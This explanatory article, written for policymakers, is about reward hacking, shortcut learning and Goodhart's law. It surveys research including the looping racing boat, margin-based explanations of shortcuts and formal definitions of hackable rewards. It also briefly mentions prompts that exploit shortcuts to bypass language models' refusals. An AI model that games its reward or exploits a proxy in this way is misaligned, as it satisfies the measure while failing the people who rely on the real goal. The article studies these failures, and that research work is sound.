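# Reward hacking, shortcut learning and the problem of matching technical objectives to policy goals

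## What does it mean for a technical objective to match a policy goal?

Reward hacking and shortcut learning are two ways in which an AI system can score well on the measure its developers trained it to improve and still fail to do what they wanted. A policy goal is a statement, in ordinary language, of what a government, an organisation or the public wants a system to achieve. For example, a transport ministry wants cars that drive safely, and a health service wants care to go to the patients who need it. Training uses a technical objective, which is a narrower formula that turns the system's performance into a number. The objective matches the policy goal to the extent that a system with a better score also does more to achieve the goal.

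### The objective as a formula

A technical objective may be called a loss, cost or reward function. A loss function scores a model's error on each training example, and training lowers the score. Many authors use "cost function" and "loss function" interchangeably. A reward function scores the behaviour of an agent, a system that acts step by step and changes its surroundings, and training raises the score. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning, and the rule by which the agent picks its actions is called its policy (no relation to public policy). Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, treat all these functions as roughly equivalent. They differ little mathematically, since minimising a loss is the same as maximising its negative.

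A common loss is the mean squared error. If yᵢ is the recorded outcome, or label, for example i, and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction, then over n examples

L = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

An agent's score over one trajectory, a complete run of behaviour such as a single drive, is in the simplest case the sum of the rewards it collects at each step:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Every symbol here stands for a number that a computer can look up or calculate, perhaps millions of times, during training. "Safe" and "fair" are not numbers of that kind, so designers have to write down a simplified proxy for what they really want. Rudner and Toner observe that good proxies are harder to find for more complex tasks. Sometimes a crude proxy works well. Predicting the next word of a text is not the same as giving a sensible answer to any question, but Rudner and Toner already described it as a powerful, if far from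 perfect, proxy for that ability.

### From goal to behaviour

Between the goal and what a system finally does there are several steps, and meaning can leak out at each of them:

policy goal → construct → proxy or target variable → objective → trained model → behaviour in use

If the policy goal is "drive safely", the construct is safety, which nobody can observe directly and engineers must gauge through indicators. Measurement theorists use the term "construct validity" for how well indicators capture a concept. Part of the goal may already be lost in defining safety, because the definition could cover only the people in the car and leave out the cyclist who swerves to avoid it or the driver who runs into the back of it when it stops for no reason.

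The proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct, such as collisions per thousand kilometres, the smallest gap to another road user, or the number of hard stops. Collisions are closest to what the ministry cares about, but they are rare, so an engineer may prefer hard stops, which are more frequent but less closely related to it. For a model that learns from records, the proxy is the target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as whether a human driver braked at a given moment. The objective then combines the chosen quantities and gives each a weight. The weights determine how many seconds of delay are acceptable for an extra metre of clearance, and few ministries have a view on that trade-off.

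Training fits a model to the objective using data from a limited set of roads and weather conditions, so two models with the same score may have learned quite different things. Finally, the car drives on streets that weren't in the training data, among other drivers who adjust to how it behaves.

*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of how meaning can be lost when a policy goal becomes a technical objective. Suppose the designers encode safe driving as always giving way. At a busy junction, the resulting car may never make its turn, even though it is working as designed and meets its objective perfectly. The ministry wanted the car to drive safely, but the objective covers only giving way and leaves out the need to make progress.

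Rudner and Toner use a coarser scheme with three levels. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy the designer builds in, and the revealed specification is what the system actually does. This scheme is good at showing that something has gone wrong but less good at showing where, because a bad proxy and a bad training result both appear as a gap between the first level and the last. The longer chain separates the two, which matters because they need different fixes. Rudner and Toner also point out that even a system with a well-specified objective can do harm if its owner intends harm or if it breaks down for an unrelated reason.

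### Two ways to score well and fail

Reward hacking means gaining a high score on a proxy through behaviour that does not serve the goal. The best-known case, which OpenAI published in 2016 and Rudner and Toner retell, concerns a boat in a racing video game. The designers wanted the agent to race, but the objective rewarded it for game points. The agent learned to score highest by looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire and never finishing the course. Researchers have since defined reward hacking formally.

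Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under changed conditions. A stable feature keeps its relation to the label when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network, as a toy example, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, it fell to random guessing because it had learned to classify the pictures by position and ignore shape.

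In both cases the score is high but the goal is unmet, and an observer who sees only the score has no cause for alarm. The causes differ. The boat exploited a gap between proxy and goal, since earning points was never the same as racing. The star-and-moon data had no such gap, because every star was labelled "star" and every moon "moon". But three rules fitted the data equally well, one based on shape, one on position and one on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Geirhos and colleagues stress that nothing in the training pictures indicated which rule the network's makers intended. More varied pictures would therefore have helped, but better labels would not. Only a different reward would fix the boat's problem, because points would measure racing no better after more hours of play on more courses.

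### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered the general problem before machine learning researchers did. In the 1970s central banks wanted to hold down inflation, which they could not set directly. Many of them instead targeted the growth of a monetary aggregate, a statistical measure of the stock of money, because it had until then kept a steady relation to national income in current prices. That relation then broke down. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, concluded in 1975, and repeats in *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (Goodhart, 2006), that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

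Goodhart (1992), in *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, recalled that the equations had failed most notoriously where the monetary aggregate had become the official target. He reported general agreement that financial innovation was mainly responsible. Deregulation and competition led banks to pay market interest rates on more kinds of deposit, which shifted the old ratio of income to money. He allowed that economists had exaggerated some of the original findings and that nobody could accurately apportion the blame. A measure that has failed as a target may still be useful as evidence. Goodhart thought some officials, notably in Britain, were wrong to stop looking at money altogether, because the fall in the growth of bank credit had just given good warning of a long recession.

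The law as Goodhart put it is an observation, and it leaves open why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- **Regressional:** whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error, as a basketball team does if it picks players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** selection pushes the proxy to values at which its old relation to the goal no longer holds, as when a gauge under-reads winds stronger than its design allows.
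- **Causal:** the person in charge intervenes and so breaks the link, as a teacher does who raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything.
- **Adversarial:** somebody else with other aims responds to the measure, as in the (possibly legendary) tale of colonial India, where people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of the theory of agents that form part of the world they act on. It rates the regressional variant the easiest to beat, while Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid it. The arithmetic shows how both can be right. Let the measure be M = G + ε, where G is the true value and ε is random error, and let both follow normal curves centred on zero with variances σ²_G and σ²_ε. The expected true value of a candidate who measures m is then

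m × σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_ε)

With equal variances, a candidate who scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. The problem is easy in the sense that one can correct for this shortfall, but no correction eliminates it. Picking the highest scorer is still the best choice, so in this case harder selection yields a smaller gain than the scores indicate but does no harm.

That comfort depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same simple model and finds only a weak form of the law when the error is normally distributed. But if the error follows a power law, under which extreme values are far more common, and its tail is thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. Beyond some point, raising the measure lowers the goal. It would therefore help anyone choosing a proxy to know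 how its largest errors behave, but an average correlation on past data provides little information about them.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects to the classification on the grounds that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair. In the monetary case, a relation collapsed because banks and their customers changed what they did, whereas in the regressional case the relation holds but the results fall short of expectations. The regressional variant is still worth keeping for anyone choosing an objective, because it affects every inexact proxy, including those that nobody is trying to game.

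A shortcut and a reward hack can also combine. A reward model learns to score answers in place of a human judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. The reward model may then learn to use length as a sign of quality, which is a shortcut. A system that tunes its answers to raise their scores produces longer answers that are no better, which is a reward hack and an example of the causal variant.

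### The question in procurement

Shen and colleagues approached the question of matching technical objectives to policy goals through government purchasing. They asked how far AI experts can check whether a system meets regulators' requirements, reasoning that a requirement protects people only if someone can check it. They examined two documents: Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, and the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*, a set of guidelines for public buyers. They sorted the technical criteria in both under seven headings familiar to AI researchers, including data checks, privacy and the design of objectives. Under each heading they asked what experts can do now, what needs further innovation in AI, and what needs help from other disciplines. They assumed that enough qualified reviewers were available, so the gaps they report are in methods,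 and hiring more people would not close them. Their conclusions rest on the judgement of eight researchers, who also spoke to officials using the checklists, rather than on an experiment.

On objectives, the Forum's guidelines advise buyers to state their problem clearly and leave the details of the solution to the supplier. That is sensible advice, and it hands the whole translation to the engineers. Shen and colleagues credit the engineers with a few tools. They can sometimes split a task into parts and test each one, for instance a car's ability to forecast the movements of others separately from its ability to plan. They can compute the set of best available trade-offs between competing aims. There is also some work on inferring what a designer really wanted from the reward function that the designer wrote. Against this stand six open problems:

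- **Metrics for metrics.** What measures would show whether an objective matches a policy goal?
- **Popular objective functions.** Statisticians know, for example, that a loss based on absolute errors is more robust than one based on squared errors. How do such facts bear on reward hacking and shortcuts?
- **Robustness to a variety of objectives.** A system that performs well under many reward functions suffers less from a flaw in any one of them, but training it is costly, above all for large models.
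- **Computational constraints.** Designers can require a model to be smooth or sparse, which often softens the effect of a faulty objective. Nobody has tied these devices firmly to the true goal, and each term added to an objective raises the question of how to weigh it.
- **Objectives and learned behaviour.** If an engineer changes one weight in the reward, how will the car's driving change?
- **Goals from behaviour.** Examples of safe driving are easy to collect, but many different reward functions would explain the same drives.

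The published version, *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, is shorter and keeps five of the six items. It drops the one on popular objective functions, which was the only one to mention reward hacking and shortcuts by name. Both versions add that the policy goal itself is sometimes unclear, as it often is in criminal justice. An objective then has nothing definite to match, and engineers can't remove that difficulty.

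The other problems on the list depend on the first, because without a way to measure how well an objective matches a goal, nobody can tell whether a new loss or constraint has improved the match. Rudner and Toner noted in 2021 that no widely applicable test or theory could ensure that a system's behaviour would stay true to its designer's intentions. Shen and colleagues found that objective design was relatively well studied in reinforcement learning but unsolved in the many other settings where people use AI, from autonomous vehicles to email completion. They also argued that, because goals often have several parts, an objective must be both faithful to the goal and "transparent in how it is faithful".

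Faithfulness is the degree to which doing better on the objective means doing better on the policy goal. Transparency is the degree to which an outsider can see which parts of the goal the objective serves, how it serves them, and which parts it omits. Legal duties to document AI systems are meant to achieve something similar. An objective can be faithful without being transparent, or transparent without being faithful. The rule "Always give way" is very transparent, since anyone who reads it can work out what will happen at the junction. A reward model trained on thousands of human verdicts about good and bad driving might follow the ministry's wishes far more closely, but no one at the ministry could tell from its millions of parameters whether it gives any weight to cyclists.

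## Why do standard loss functions teach models shortcuts?

Most classifiers learn by lowering a loss called cross-entropy, or log-loss. For each example, the model assigns a probability to every possible label, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded label. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore produce a large loss, and a model that is already right can always lower its loss slightly by becoming more confident.

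If there are only two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, the model computes a score f(x) from the input x, and the loss on one example is

ℓ = log(1 + e^(−y·f(x)))

Statisticians call the product y·f(x) the margin. It is positive when the model is right, and its size grows with the model's confidence. The loss depends only on the margin, so two models with the same margins have the same loss, even if one recognises waterbirds by their bodies and the other by the water behind them.

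### When the shortcut adds information

The usual explanation of shortcut learning is that shortcuts help models predict the training labels. Suppose that a stable feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and a shortcut 80% of the time, with independent errors. A model that uses only the stable feature can reach an average log-loss of 0.33, while one that uses both can reach 0.25. The best possible predictor for the training data therefore relies partly on the shortcut, and training that finds this predictor has worked as designed. The model can make more errors later, when the shortcut's relation to the label changes.

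Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that this account does not cover tasks in which the stable feature fully determines the label. In a photograph of a celebrity, for example, hair colour determines whether the right label is "blond". Once a model has identified the hair colour, the person's gender adds no information, and the model could reduce the loss to zero using hair colour alone. Image models still rely on gender, because most of the blond people in the standard training set are women.

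### A worked example

To find out why, Puli and colleagues built a small artificial task. Each example has a label y, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and 300 input numbers. One input equals the label and is the perfect stable feature. Another is the shortcut z, which agrees with the label 90% of the time, multiplied by 10. The remaining 298 are random noise:

x = (10·z, y, δ₁, …, δ₂₉₈)

The model is linear, meaning it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Puli and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples using gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For the test, they reversed the shortcut so that it agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A model with all its weight on the stable feature would have scored 100% on both the training and test sets.

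The trained model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, which is below chance. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was around one billionth, so the optimiser had not got stuck, but test accuracy was still below chance. On new examples, the model was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it did not. Yet it had correctly classified every training example where the shortcut was wrong. The stable feature had too little weight to override the shortcut in those cases, so the model must also have relied on noise, in effect memorising the exceptions.

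The factor of 10 gives the shortcut a head start. With all weights at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average product of label and input, which is 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 for the shortcut and 1 for the stable feature. Because the shortcut is also ten times as large as an input, after one step it contributes 80 times as much to the score. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a general condition of this kind for a simple model. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share α of the examples, the model learns it faster exactly when

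(strength of shortcut) × (2α − 1) > strength of stable feature

A head start need not last, though, and the stable feature was available throughout.

### The pull of the maximum margin

Log-loss never quite reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss again, so the weights grow without end and only their direction settles. For large margins the loss on an example is roughly e^(−margin), which means that nearly all the remaining loss comes from the examples with the smallest margins, and gradient descent keeps working on those. Earlier mathematical work had proved that the direction it tends towards is the max-margin solution, the set of weights w with

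the smallest ‖w‖² such that yᵢ·(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

Training therefore ends up near the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every example a margin of at least 1, and a feature with large values needs only a small weight. The stable feature alone needs a weight of 1, which squares to 1. The shortcut needs a weight of 0.1, which squares to 0.01, for all the examples it gets right. The model must also fit the exceptions. Suppose there is only one, and the model sets its noise weights to a small multiple γ of that example's noise values, with the sign of its label. This raises the exception's margin by about 298γ, since every squared noise value adds to it. The margin of any other example moves up or down by only about 17γ (17 is roughly the square root of 298), because the products of its noise values with the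 exception's mostly cancel. By a rough calculation, the squared weights for shortcut and noise together sum to 0.04, one twenty-fifth of the sum for the stable feature alone.

The bill rises with the number of exceptions, and the theorem that Puli and colleagues prove reflects this. Take n training examples, of which k are exceptions, with d inputs and a shortcut multiplied by B. For large enough n, the max-margin solution leans more on the shortcut than on the stable feature, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), if

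k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/k)

for some constants C₁ and C₂. The worked example has about 100 exceptions in 1,000, which puts it right at the edge of the first condition, so it is better to read it as an experiment alongside the theorem than as an instance of it.

The proof is also limited to linear models, a perfect stable feature, and losses that fall off exponentially as the margin grows. It does not require more parameters than training examples, although many earlier explanations of shortcut learning relied on that surplus. Puli and colleagues saw the same failure in experiments with neural networks, but they have no proof for that case. The choice of optimiser may matter too. They cite proofs that Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, has a similar bias towards large margins, while *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) associates Adam with a different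 kind of margin, in which the size of a set of weights is measured by its largest single weight.

### Losses that even out the margins

A model that relied only on the stable feature would give every example the same margin. In the worked example the converse is also true. Requiring the same margin b on all 1,000 examples gives 1,000 equations in 300 unknown weights, and their only solution puts a weight of b on the stable feature and zero on everything else. Puli and colleagues therefore proposed losses that fall as the margin grows up to a threshold and rise beyond it. One of them, which they took over from earlier work under the name of spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on large scores:

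ℓ = log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) + λ·f(x)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another loss from the same family brought test accuracy in the linear task close to 100%.

They then tried these losses on three standard datasets. CelebA is the hair-colour task. In Waterbirds, the model tells waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is whether the background is water or land. In CivilComments, the model judges whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. The table gives percentage accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Just Train Twice is a rival method that uses a first model to guess which examples are exceptions, then gives them more weight when training a second.

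| Training method | Group labels available for tuning | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | yes | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Log-loss with penalty | yes | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Just Train Twice | yes | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 |
| Log-loss | no | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Log-loss with penalty | no | 70.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.4 |

Each figure averages only two training runs, so small differences mean little. The lower half is closer to what a public buyer would face, because nobody has marked which of its examples fit the shortcut and which contradict it. The penalty helps on all three datasets, but the model still misclassifies between a fifth and a third of the group it does worst on.

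The optimiser's settings also mattered. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy under ordinary log-loss varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero). Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both stop the margins from growing too far apart. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also reports that large learning rates protect against shortcuts. A procurement document that names only the loss would leave these settings uncontrolled.

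### Easy features and good features

The factor of 10 in the worked example is an example of what *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls availability, which is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. The paper contrasts this with predictivity, or how reliably the feature indicates the label. The researchers created artificial data in which a stable feature predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut did so less often, and they varied how strongly each showed up in the input. When the shortcut was available enough, neural networks relied more on it than on the stable feature, even though it was the worse predictor, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks.

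Hermann and colleagues found the same result with images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was less informative. This may be why backgrounds, which fill most of a photograph, so often become shortcuts. When the researchers removed patches of the background from images in the Waterbirds dataset, or removed the background's colour, the network got better at classifying birds whose background pointed to the wrong label.

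One finding by Hermann and colleagues seems to contradict the worked example. Their linear models were almost free of this bias, and they proved under simplifying assumptions that availability makes no difference to a linear network. The conflict probably comes from their data. Each input has 100 numbers, but all are mixtures of just two features. A model therefore has no independent noise it can use to memorise exceptions, and no linear rule gets every training example right. Log-loss then has its minimum at finite weights, and multiplying a feature by 10 divides its weight by 10 without changing the predictions. Puli and colleagues similarly attribute an earlier, more reassuring result about linear models to the absence of noise inputs.

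### Whether the early lead lasts

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained with squared error on clustered data, where the examples that fit the shortcut form the larger clusters. The model learns the shortcut first because its error along each direction in the data shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λ is larger for directions that big clusters dominate.

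More of this preference remains at the end of training when the points in each cluster scatter more widely. For cluster centres of length 1 at right angles to each other, the formula of Lim and colleagues gives a weight of 0.47 to a cluster with 90% of the data and 0.09 to a cluster with 10%, if the variance within clusters is 1. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. Lim and colleagues also show that the preference can persist when a penalty controls the margins, and conclude that the tendency to maximize the margin is not the only major cause of shortcut learning.

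*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) returns to log-loss but makes the stable feature harder to compute. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, while the shortcut is a single input that usually matches the label. The paper proves that a small network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If exceptions, where the shortcut does not match the label, become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 0% on them and to 100% on the other examples. If exceptions remain a fixed share of the examples, there is only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but does not forget the shortcut. The network sees fresh examples at every step and so has nothing to memorise, which shows that shortcut learning can occur without memorised exceptions.

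*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) gives a more optimistic account. It treats each training example as a player that can push the network towards either the shortcut or the stable feature, and whose payoff is the fall in its own loss. Under the paper's assumptions, the players all end up pushing towards the shortcut if every training step uses the whole dataset, but towards the stable feature if each step uses a small random batch, as is normal in practice.

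Li and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where colour matched the label 90% of the time. Test accuracy was 97.10% after training on the whole dataset and 98.06% after training on small batches. This is weak support, because the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the scores are a poor measure of reliance on colour. Their analysis of what each example contributed to training is stronger evidence. The contributions separated by colour when training used the whole dataset and by digit when it used small batches. The theory also assumes squared error and separate parts of the network for the two features.

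LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires very large batches, which average out most of the randomness that Li and colleagues rely on, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. In all these accounts, a model learns a sufficiently strong or common shortcut first. They differ on whether further training removes the shortcut's advantage, and none of them establishes whether it does so in a large commercial model.

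### Equal loss, different behaviour

In the worked example, many sets of weights classify the training data perfectly and have a loss close to zero. The loss hardly distinguishes between them, although the maximum-margin argument can be used to predict which of them gradient descent will favour. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. They trained models that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes such things as the order of the examples. Models of eye disease that scored alike on ordinary test photographs performed differently on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. An auditor who knew only the loss, the data and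 the ordinary test score could not have told these models apart.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied pneumonia detection using about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new images from both and on images from Indiana. The probability that the network ranked a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it was 0.931 at the training hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. About a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against roughly 1% of those from the NIH, and a network could tell the two sources apart more than 99.9% of the time. Recognizing the hospital was therefore an excellent shortcut to the diagnosis in the training data, but it was useless in Indiana. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) notes more generally that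 a shortcut can stay hidden as long as the held-out data share the same correlation.

### Shortcuts in recent models

Language models learn with log-loss too, usually by predicting the next word. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that they rely on correlations between a text's grammatical form and its subject area, and that prompts exploiting this reliance can bypass their refusals of harmful requests. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 tentative because it could not confirm that these models had trained on the dataset in question. It did not test reasoning models.

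*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reviews related evidence, including a 2025 finding by De Leeuw and colleagues that language models faced with arithmetic in unfamiliar symbols relied on the meanings they had already learned. In 2026, Chen and colleagues obtained large gains in causal reasoning by training on synthetic problems, but did not check whether the models had learned to reason or had found a new shortcut. Shortcuts can also make errors harder to detect. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that, in experiments with spurious correlations of varying strength, the correlations undermined methods of detecting false statements, including methods based on the model's own confidence.

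*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* searched inside trained vision models for shortcuts that had not been specified in advance. Suppressing the suspected shortcuts substantially improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. These are old benchmarks, so the result is stronger evidence about standard training than about the newest commercial systems.

### What the common losses aim at

Statisticians know a good deal about common loss functions, but much of this knowledge is about a different question from the policy maker's. Suppose an ambulance service wants to predict response times. Of ten similar calls, nine took 8 minutes and one took 60.

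| Loss | Formula for one example | Best single prediction | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (y − ŷ)² | the mean | 13.2 minutes |
| Absolute error | \|y − ŷ\| | the median | 8 minutes |
| Log-loss | −log of the probability given to the recorded label | the true frequency | a 10% chance of a long wait |

Minimizing absolute error is more robust because one extreme case hardly changes the prediction. This is useful if the extreme case is a recording error, but if it is a patient who waited an hour, the prediction barely reflects the person the service may care about most. Minimizing squared error takes that patient into account but predicts a time that matches none of the ten calls. A policy maker needs to know which errors a loss penalizes heavily, which people those errors are likely to affect, and what the trained model will do when conditions change. The table helps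 with the first question, provided that the recorded outcome is the right one to predict.

The formulas give less guidance about shortcuts, because whether a model learns them depends on the data as well as the loss. With labels of +1 and −1, squared error equals (1 − y·f(x))², so it already pushes every margin towards 1. In the worked example, a model that minimised either squared error or absolute error would rely only on the stable feature. Yet Lim and colleagues found that squared error favours shortcuts in their clustered data, where no linear rule can give every example the same margin. A rule such as "use squared error to avoid shortcuts" would therefore hold in the worked example but not in the clustered data.

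### Would better data be enough?

Developers can leave the loss alone and collect more varied data instead, which is a good remedy if they know the shortcut and can break its correlation with the label. If the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time, then α = 0.5 and the term 2α − 1 in the condition for the shortcut's head start is zero, so the head start disappears. But the wrong kind of variety can create a shortcut. Zech and colleagues pooled images from two hospitals, and the difference in pneumonia rates made the hospital informative about the label. When they resampled the images to give both hospitals the same rate, the network's performance held up in Indiana. A tenfold difference in the rates improved results at the two original hospitals without a similar gain in Indiana.

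Giving the exceptions more weight does not always help either. Puli and colleagues note that reweighting leads to the same max-margin solution. Discarding ordinary examples until the groups balance does change the solution, but it leaves a smaller dataset that a model can more easily memorise.

Distributionally robust training goes further and replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group:

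minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, …, L_G

where L_g is the average loss in group g. This comes closer to what many policy goals demand, since a health service answers for its worst-served patients as well as its average ones. In the worked example, however, it would have had little to correct. The ordinary model had already driven the loss on the exceptions almost to zero by memorising them, so even the worst group looked fine in training. The method needs some further device to hold back memorisation, such as a strong penalty on the weights.

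*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* observes that most remedies assume somebody has already identified the shortcut. Margin control avoids the need for group labels, which some remedies require, at least where a stable feature determines the label, but it left large errors in the tests without group labels. For X-rays, people who know how scanners, patients and records differ between hospitals have to list the likely shortcuts.

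## When does optimising a reward harder make the real outcome worse?

More data would not have fixed the racing boat's reward, and the better an agent gets at raising a flawed reward, the more likely it is to find the flaw. But many flawed rewards do no harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes work in which Alexander Pan and colleagues trained agents on hand-built imperfect rewards in nine settings, and hacking occurred in five. A useful definition of reward hacking should distinguish those five from the other four.

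### Two formal definitions

Write J(π) for the average total reward that an agent earns when it follows the policy π. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the agent has two policies available, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy and a true reward are hackable if some change in the agent's behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, because the proxy and the owner never rank two choices of rooms in opposite orders.

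The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the kitchen for certain is worth 1 to the owner but 0 on the proxy, while tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic is worth 0.5 on both. The coin toss therefore scores higher on the proxy even though it is worth less to the owner.

The same thing happens with almost any proxy. Suppose a pair of true and proxy rewards is unhackable, and neither gives every policy the same value. Take a policy that both rewards rate best and one that both rate worst, and let the agent choose randomly between them at the start, picking the best with probability λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the value of this lottery rises from the minimum to the maximum under either reward. Any other policy π therefore matches the lottery's true value at some λ = α and its proxy value at some λ = β. If α and β differ, the lottery halfway between them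 is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable proxy must therefore have α = β for every π, so it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

Agents whose choices depend only on the current situation cannot run such a lottery. The proof is harder for these agents, but Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion. It holds for any set of policies with "volume", roughly one in which the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in every direction. It still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

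Skalse and colleagues found that if an agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, there is always a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions. Each policy has a list of visit counts, which record how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the theorem holds only if these lists, treated as points, do not all lie on one straight line. With just two policies, for example, a proxy that is not indifferent between them can only agree with the true reward or reverse it. The correction matters little for modern agents, because neural networks usually output probabilities that training can adjust continuously, so the negative result applies to them.

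Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts a behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as seriously as the opposite, although an optimiser is unlikely to find such a behaviour. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. A hackable pair may also never lead to hacking in practice. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against hacking, but it cannot distinguish Pan's five settings from the other four.

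Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how people choose proxies. A designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as that of human drivers, and picks a quantity that goes with success under that behaviour. Their definition accordingly requires the proxy P to have a positive correlation with the true reward R,

r = Cov(P, R) / (σ_P · σ_R) > 0

where the covariance and the standard deviations σ are taken over the situations and actions that arise under a reference policy for the agent. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the reference policy does. The correlation excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with a minus sign in front, which nobody would have called a proxy to begin with. The reference supplies a threshold, so an agent that turns out merely mediocre has not hacked anything.

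The two definitions can give different results for the cleaning robot. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the trained robot cleans only the attic, for a true value of 1. If the reference robot cleans each room half the time, independently, it averages 1.5, and the trained robot has hacked its reward under the reference-based definition. If the reference robot cleans each room a quarter of the time, it averages 0.75, and the trained robot is an improvement. The correlation between proxy and true value is 0.58 in both cases. Skalse and colleagues would call the proxy and true reward a hackable pair either way. A public buyer will usually care more about the comparison with current practice, but the result then depends on which current practice is used as the reference.

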